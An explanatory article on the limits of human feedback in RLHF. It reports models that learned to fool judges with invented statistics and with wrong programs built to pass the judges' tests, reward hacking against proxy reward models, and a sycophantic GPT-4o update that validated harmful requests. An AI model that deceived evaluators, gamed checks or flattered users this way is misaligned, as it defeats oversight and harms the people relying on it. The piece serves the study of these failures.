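There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the experiment rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different judges' verdicts.

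Human judges then assessed answers to 250 questions per task. For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering could run the code and had ten minutes. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written an answer.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
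|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of wrong answers accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first column and 18.3 in the last. Wen and colleagues calculated this share only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

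The judges' error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Approval in that column rose by only 6 points, although acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24. If the model was right about as often as before, the judges had probably become less willing to accept its right answers. Training seems to have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, rather than making every answer more persuasive.

The judges used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the column, made more errors after training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

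Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. These models became more accurate, and the judges accepted their wrong answers much less often than wrong answers from the models trained for approval. The reward therefore mattered more than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Before the reinforcement learning, the reading model's errors were often easy to notice. Its argument might begin by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, or include an invented quotation unrelated to the question. The trained model still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its answer. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics, and a judge agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported it. It also picked out real fragments of a passage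 that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its faulty reasoning about causes became harder to spot.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed the judges' own tests. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, yet the judge easily found its mistake because the code was divided into clearly separated functions. The trained model's program used nested loops and no helper functions. Judges who couldn't follow such code relied on their tests, which the model had learned to pass. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

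Wen and colleagues tried to detect this problem by looking inside the model. They used a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when its prompt contained a trigger. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing. Such a probe may have nothing to detect if the model doesn't represent its program as faulty.

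### Paying for what the judge believes

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them right, and judges approve 65% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. It gets 55 approvals. If ten of its wrong answers become right, it gets 57. If it instead makes its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones, it gets 65. After that, greater accuracy doesn't increase approvals, because judges approve right and wrong answers at the same rate. If judges approved every right answer and no wrong ones, the model could gain approvals only by being right more often.

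By the same arithmetic, approval training favours answers that merely sound sure, as Diogo Almeida has complained. It also favours flattery, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, if the flattery makes an answer seem better than it is.

The robot hand from 2017, which only appeared to grasp an object, is the first clear instance of this problem in this line of work. Its raters knew what they wanted but misjudged what had happened. OpenAI wrote at the time that the algorithm was only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviours "look correct". Adding thick lines to the picture solved the problem for the robot hand, but there is no equivalent visual aid for judging a 5,000-token passage.

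### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended effect of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They had wanted to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The cause was in the training code, which cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. Using GPT-4o to check, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the story, could not have recognised it. The reward model could reward little besides a persuasive argument.

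Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full story, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased.

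Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was intentional, since real raters don't have time to check long documents either. Simulating this is reasonable, but their paper doesn't mention it, and a rater who has skimmed a story still knows more than one who has never seen it. Accuracy rose in the run that rewarded correctness, so if that run used the shortened stories, they can't have prevented all learning.

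The replication also has gaps, since Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short and the model's programs limited to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which could account for some of the trouble judges had reading it.

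Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than the one in the original title. Training with a reward that can't detect correctness teaches a model to write arguments that mislead real people, even when they have the passage and are paid to get the answer right. When the reward model can check the answer, similar training can make the model more accurate. How often ordinary RLHF resembles the first case depends on how much its raters can check.

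The judges had only three minutes for a passage that takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, the judges' skill or the size of the models, so their experiment can't show how quickly the effect would shrink with more careful judges. A larger model would presumably give fewer wrong answers, but those answers might be more convincing.

### Over-optimising against a simulated judge

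The judges in Wen's experiment were wrong about the answers, but a reward model can also be wrong in predicting the judges' verdicts. Measuring this second error takes a great many human verdicts, because researchers need new ones at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these verdicts by using a model in place of the human judges.

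Gao and colleagues took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to produce 100,000 artificial preference comparisons between pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on them, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They used the smaller models to train a language model or to select among its answers. At each stage they could check the gold score, which the training never used.

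The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the one it started from. Two simple curves fitted the results:

- picking the best of *n* answers: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss. Both depend on the reward model. The researchers worked out the first curve from selections among up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

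With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score on the first curve peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. For best-of-*n* selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 30, the most that Meta used in one step for Llama 3.1, gives d ≈ 1.6 and a score of about 1.07, which is most of the possible gain while still well short of the peak. Halving β would double both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs.

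Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could train against them for longer before it got worse. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started out better, so it gained less from the training, and it peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

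They offer two explanations for the shape of the curves. The first is that part of any learned score is noise, so choosing the answer with the highest score partly selects for lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of an apparent gain is real. In the simple cases they analysed, noise of this kind makes the gain smaller but can't turn it into a loss. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is answers unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in all its comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond what anybody wants.

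Replacing the reward model during training should help with the second problem. If a developer covers the same distance in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula gains a term of βd log k. Six rounds would add about 1.8βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

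Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when they deliberately mislabelled about a third of them.

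They explain this with the example of picking the best answer from a growing number. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best one improves more and more slowly as the number grows, and a developer can learn about at most 2*M* answers from *M* comparisons. In this idealised version, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000 to the fourth power, or a trillion. The distance a policy can safely move also grows only with the logarithm of *M*. For small reward models, a plain logarithm fits the measurements about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

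A simulated judge lets researchers measure one kind of failure cleanly, but it can't make the mistakes a tired, hurried or deceived person would, because its preferences are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the robot hand as an example of what their experiment leaves out. They also note that the gold model and the models trained to imitate it may share errors, so the simulation could be misleading about real raters.

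Wen's training succeeded by the standard of human approval, which rose in all three set-ups. A larger reward model trained on more verdicts would have predicted the judges better, including their mistakes. Developers therefore need better judging, rather than more data, to bring the reward closer to the truth.

### Giving raters a critic

One way to improve human judgement is to have another model point out problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's code.

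OpenAI trained the critic with RLHF as well, so it too could learn to win approval with a convincing complaint about correct code. To address this, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and record them. When the contractors then rated criticisms of those programs, they already knew about at least one real fault. Without the inserted bugs, contractors agreed less about which criticism was better, and the resulting critics were worse.

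Contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human's 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, and more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, five times the limit in Wen's experiment. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, so more time and skill evidently don't make a rater reliable. McAleese and colleagues thought people caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library.

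CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones wrote more complete criticisms than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did by itself.

The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, they asked a person to reread the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of cases that person found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had singled out. Even so, raters had given top marks to a fair number of bad answers in the training data.

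McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on the assisted ratings, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that this could fail because a critic might push all raters towards the same mistake. Unaided raters make more varied mistakes, and a policy can exploit consistent errors more easily.

### Working back from a mistaken belief

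Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a different remedy, which is to change how the developer interprets the rater's verdict rather than the verdict itself. In their theory, a rater values certain features of an AI system's behavior, such as whether the hand is holding the object. The reward should depend on which of these features are actually present, but the verdict depends on which ones the rater believes are present.

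Suppose a rater gives a clip of the robot hand 1 point because it seems to show a grasp. Ordinary RLHF credits the point to whatever the robot did, which was hovering. A developer who knows that the rater believed they saw a grasp can credit the point to grasping instead, so hovering gets no points even though the rater approved of the clip.

Lang and Forré also work out when this is possible. Some changes to the values a rater places on features would alter the true reward but leave every verdict the same. If the raters never see the back of the object, for example, their verdicts can't show how much they would mind a scratch there. The researchers call a model of the rater's beliefs complete if it leaves no such ambiguity, and prove that the developer can then recover the true reward from the feedback.

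The proof assumes that the rater's beliefs are known and that the rater can put an exact value on everything they observe. Lang and Forré then relax the first assumption and propose using large pretrained models to represent what raters believe. For the robot hand, the camera angle is enough to work out the mistake. In Wen's reading task, the developer would need to know which quotations were invented and which of those a judge had believed.

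## Clinicians rating mental health answers, 2026: when qualified judges disagree

Every question in Wen's experiment had a right answer, so the judges could be wrong. There may be no answer key when psychiatrists judge a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score the same 360 replies on eight qualities, and the psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight.

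Such conversations are a tiny share of what chatbots handle, but there are many of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### Eight scores for each reply

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. They varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. In one message about drinking, the user mentions only an after-work routine that has become "more... elaborate", while in another version the user admits to drinking far more than ever. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to all 90 messages.

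The psychiatrists had all trained in the United States. Rater A had four years of clinical experience and treated children and adolescents, rater B had 13 years and treated adults, and rater C had eight years and treated both. They spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then rated the replies alone, without knowing which model had written each one.

The clinicians scored every quality from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), including the two harm scales, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. "Boundaries" covers whether the reply is clear about the limits of an AI model and recommends professional help when needed.

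| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
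| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Scores vary partly because some replies are better than others, partly because some raters are stricter, and partly because raters react differently to the same reply. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from differences between the replies. It would be 1 if the psychiatrists always agreed on a reply's score, and 0 if their scores reflected no shared view of which replies were better. By a common convention, values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement.

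For boundaries, the value of 0.087 means that about 9% of the variation came from differences between replies and 91% from the raters. One psychiatrist's score is therefore almost no help in predicting another's for the same reply. Averaging all three raters' scores raises the reliability only to 0.223. By the standard formula for averages, it would take about 32 psychiatrists who disagreed as much as these three to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent". That would make the average stable without reducing the disagreement between individual psychiatrists.

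The intraclass correlation can also be low because the replies are similar. Most scores on the harm scales were near the top, so the raters had few differences between replies to agree on. The disagreement looks milder when measured in points, with a typical score about half a point from the middle of the three scores.

In Jafari and colleagues' table, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. They disagreed least about ADHD, at 0.461. The paper nonetheless reports that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, and the six replies that divided the psychiatrists most all concerned one or the other.

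### Three ideas of a good reply

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists explained their scores. Rater A first asked of every reply, "could this hurt someone?", and was fairly generous to those that passed. Rater B worried about replies that were safe but so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again. Rater C stressed that a reply might suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another, and that the model has no information about how isolated the user is or whom they can turn to.

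For this reason, rater C gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. Hardly any replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Rater A thought it enough that a reply suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

A and C agree about what the reply says but disagree about what an AI model owes a person in distress, so more careful reading wouldn't change either score. If C had overlooked some disclaimers, a second look would have corrected the error, and averaging over many raters would have reduced the effect of such slips. But averaging 4 and 2 gives 3, which the scale defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way.

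Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped, since one of the psychiatrists would have had to give up a defensible view. But they may be underestimating how much their scale contributed to the disagreement. It defines a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, so a reply that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious score. C went by the missing disclaimer, and A by the absence of overstepping. Asking about the two separately might have removed much of the disagreement about the score, though not about how much a disclaimer matters.

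It is also unclear how much of this disagreement would carry over to preference comparisons. If psychiatrist A gives two replies 4 and 5 while psychiatrist C gives them 2 and 3, the intraclass correlation counts the difference in strictness as disagreement, even though both prefer the second reply. OpenAI switched from scores to comparisons in 2019 largely for this reason. Jafari and colleagues collected no comparisons, so they can't tell how often the psychiatrists would have preferred different replies. The interviews suggest this would sometimes happen, for instance when choosing between a cold reply that is certainly safe and a warm one that is slightly less certain to be safe.

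Of the three raters, C saw the least danger in the replies, while being the strictest about disclaimers. C gave high scores on the harm scales, where the paper defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues misread those scores as meaning that C saw the most danger.

### What a checklist can settle

Clinicians can agree much more closely than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians assessed 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three clinicians on each. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.77. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study reached 0.147 overall on the same measure.

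The clinicians used a 30-item form that mostly covered specific behaviour. One item was whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when it needed to. Raters can agree on that more easily than on a score for empathy. An AI model given the same form matched the clinicians' majority verdict about as well as the clinicians matched one another, with an alpha of 0.81.

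Other things differed besides the form. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind the test, and the researchers gave them feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. They still disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician called the chatbot's behaviour best practice and another saw high potential for harm. The rules may exaggerate these disagreements, because the worst item ticked in a category determines the whole rating.

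OpenAI took a similar approach when it retrained GPT-5 for sensitive conversations. It wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour and drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies or rated the models' replies. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed on ordinary tasks (73%). OpenAI's figures aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with an alpha coefficient.

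A checklist produces agreement partly because someone has to settle the contested question before rating starts, in this case whether an answer needs a disclaimer. Once the form requires one, A and C will both notice if it is missing.

### From 60% of the vote to 98% of the answers

Suppose nobody has decided, and raters choose between reply A, which has no disclaimer, and reply B, which has one. Sixty per cent prefer A and 40% prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits this vote by scoring A above B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

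If the model started out equally likely to give either reply, the odds in favour of A under the formula for the ideal policy are exp(0.41/β) to 1. With β = 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Score gap | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 | A's share, β = 0.02 |
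|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The reward model reproduces the vote exactly. The distortion comes from the second step, which raises the voting odds to the power 1/β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where minority preferences have virtually no effect on the model's output. They also point out that the starting model's probabilities affect the result. If that model gave A 20% of the time, training with β = 1 would bring A to 27%, not 60%.

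These are ideal results, and developers often stop training well before reaching them. A figure of 98% is also sometimes reasonable, because if all the raters wanted the same thing and 40% of them made a mistake, the model should give A every time. The votes look the same whether the 40% were careless or held a different view, so training treats principled disagreement the same way as error.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards the model for varying its answers, so that if 60% of raters prefer answer A, the model gives A 60% of the time. In their experiments on two small models, this brought the finished model 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences, by their own measure. That seems right for a restaurant chain that asks a model what its customers would like to eat, which is close to their example. It is less attractive for a person in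 crisis, because the reply would follow one of two clinical philosophies, chosen at random in proportion to the raters' votes.

### Preference learning as a voting rule

With more than two replies, it is no longer obvious which one should win a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference learning implicitly ranks replies by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any scores. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

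Suppose answer A is warm and has no disclaimer, B is warm and has one, and C is curt and has one. Sixty per cent of raters rank them A, B, C, from best to worst. The other 40% insist on a disclaimer and rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

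B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to both alternatives. This may well be a good outcome, since B is nobody's last choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones, and mentions the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. In practice, a model generates the replies that raters compare, and it may produce many near-copies of one reply. Halpern and colleagues report that such copies can change the scores of the other replies, so the ranking partly depends on which replies the model generates.

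Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. Reply A wins both of its contests, so it would now come first.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda count drops to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A leads with 60%. There is no evidence that paid raters do this, but a group that wanted to influence a model would have a reason to. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a learning method, the Median-of-MLEs, designed to leave raters little to gain by lying.

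A more ordinary problem is that a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, who are mostly well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, so most users have slightly less to read, but a few may miss their chance to go to college. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone.

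Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the same weights determine every reply's score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this limited flexibility can make a reward model rank two replies in the wrong order even when all the raters agree on which is better.

### Who gets a vote

Who votes matters at least as much as how the votes are combined. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found it still unclear how to collect human feedback efficiently, effectively and without bias, especially on subjective matters.

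Hannah Rose Kirk then led the collection of a dataset meant to help, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples that roughly matched the populations of Britain and the United States. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values or something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Unlike OpenAI's contractors, the participants had no instructions about what makes an answer good.

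Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. They broadly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89. They were far more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54.

PRISM's participants were a much broader group than InstructGPT's pool of about 40 contractors, but they all spoke English and worked through the survey platform Prolific. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

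OpenAI ran a survey in 2025 to compare public views with its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers using the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

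The 80% figure somewhat overstates agreement with the Model Spec. As OpenAI points out, the document leaves room for interpretation, and GPT-5 Thinking had been trained on data related to human preferences.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some, deferred others and set some aside for reasons of principle or practicality. It explained that people who judge one answer at a time don't have to consider wider risks, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. That is a fair point, but it also means that the participants advised OpenAI and had no vote on the outcome. OpenAI also didn't check with them that the proposals reflected what they meant.

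A researcher who read the survey responses to one conversation concluded that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which an automated analysis had missed. In October 2025 OpenAI revised the Model Spec, asking for closer attention to such signs, though it described this as making a longstanding goal explicit.

### What the remedies cost

The least disruptive remedy is to keep one reward model but train it to represent disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues train theirs to predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where raters are divided. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Judging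 each answer by the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, but accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell slightly, from 68% to 66%. This method also gives a veto to whoever objects most strongly, which is sensible for instructions on making weapons but much less so for politics.

Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each group of raters with similar preferences. A chatbot could then show several answers, or give the one that suits the user's stated preferences. Jafari and colleagues recommend something close to this for clinicians, who would declare their approach before rating so developers could keep the approaches apart. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. For a general chatbot, somebody has to decide which groups exist and which group's model should answer, and the chatbot may not know whether it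 is talking to a curious student or a person in danger. Each group also needs to supply enough comparisons to train its own model.

Models can also be tailored to individual users. Training a separate model for each user would require far too much data, so the usual approach is to learn a few dimensions along which people's preferences differ, then place each user on them after a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A user with delusions may prefer answers that confirm them.

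Written rules avoid some of these problems because people can argue about them before a model acts on them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes explicit, understandable rules and a process for revising them. But whoever writes the rules must still choose among people's views, so Halpern and colleagues treat a model's written constitution as another case of combining preferences.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's survey, illustrates the choice. It published about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. No answer can fully satisfy both. The researchers therefore also made a shorter version with up to four compatible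 criteria per prompt, chosen mainly for their high average ratings. It includes neither of the two conflicting Senegal criteria. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

They also tested the criteria on new answers. In both versions, the criteria ranked a pair of answers the same way as the participants' combined ranking about three-quarters of the time, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

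People may not prefer answers that follow their own rules. In PRISM, the qualities participants called important beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer.

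## GPT-4o, April 2025: an update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the update partly with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The updated model agreed with users and praised them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle, so it made no announcement. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, which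 also gives the company's fullest account of the causes.

The update caused worse problems than flattery. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

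OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its post of 2 May gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

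By 2025 OpenAI was training its models on several rewards at once, covering whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec, and liked by users. Each reward had a weight. In such a system, changes that are harmless separately can add up. OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the combined reward puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes takes 0.6 off that lead. The candid answer is still 0.4 ahead after either change alone, but 0.2 behind after both. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the formula for the ideal policy with β = 0.1 has it giving the candid answer 98% of the time after one change and 12% of the time after both. Testing each change separately could therefore miss the problem.

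OpenAI also didn't say what the primary signal was. If it came from a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, then the raters' judgement had been restraining another kind of human judgement.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might do and on answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

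The offline tests, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it called "vibe checks". The staff didn't name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. Those users seemed to like it.

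OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, even though a few people were uneasy about it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

The A/B test was almost certain to favour the update. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up votes. If flattery earns votes, a more flattering model does better in the test, and a larger test only measures this apparent improvement more precisely. OpenAI's researchers had called a similar arrangement perilous in 2019, when the same pool of raters supplied GPT-2's training data and judged the results.

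A useful test needs a measure that flattery can't raise. For instance, a tester can ask a model for comments on the same poem twice, claiming to have written it only the second time, and see whether the second set of comments is kinder. Researchers published a test of this kind in 2023.

Users noticed the problem within days. They had voted on single answers but complained about a pattern, which probably explains how people can prefer flattery and still object to it. A compliment can seem sincere until every idea gets one. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, reports that users found the model's feedback meaningless once it would validate any position. Others valued the validation, and some used ChatGPT as a form of therapy.

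### How much raters reward agreement

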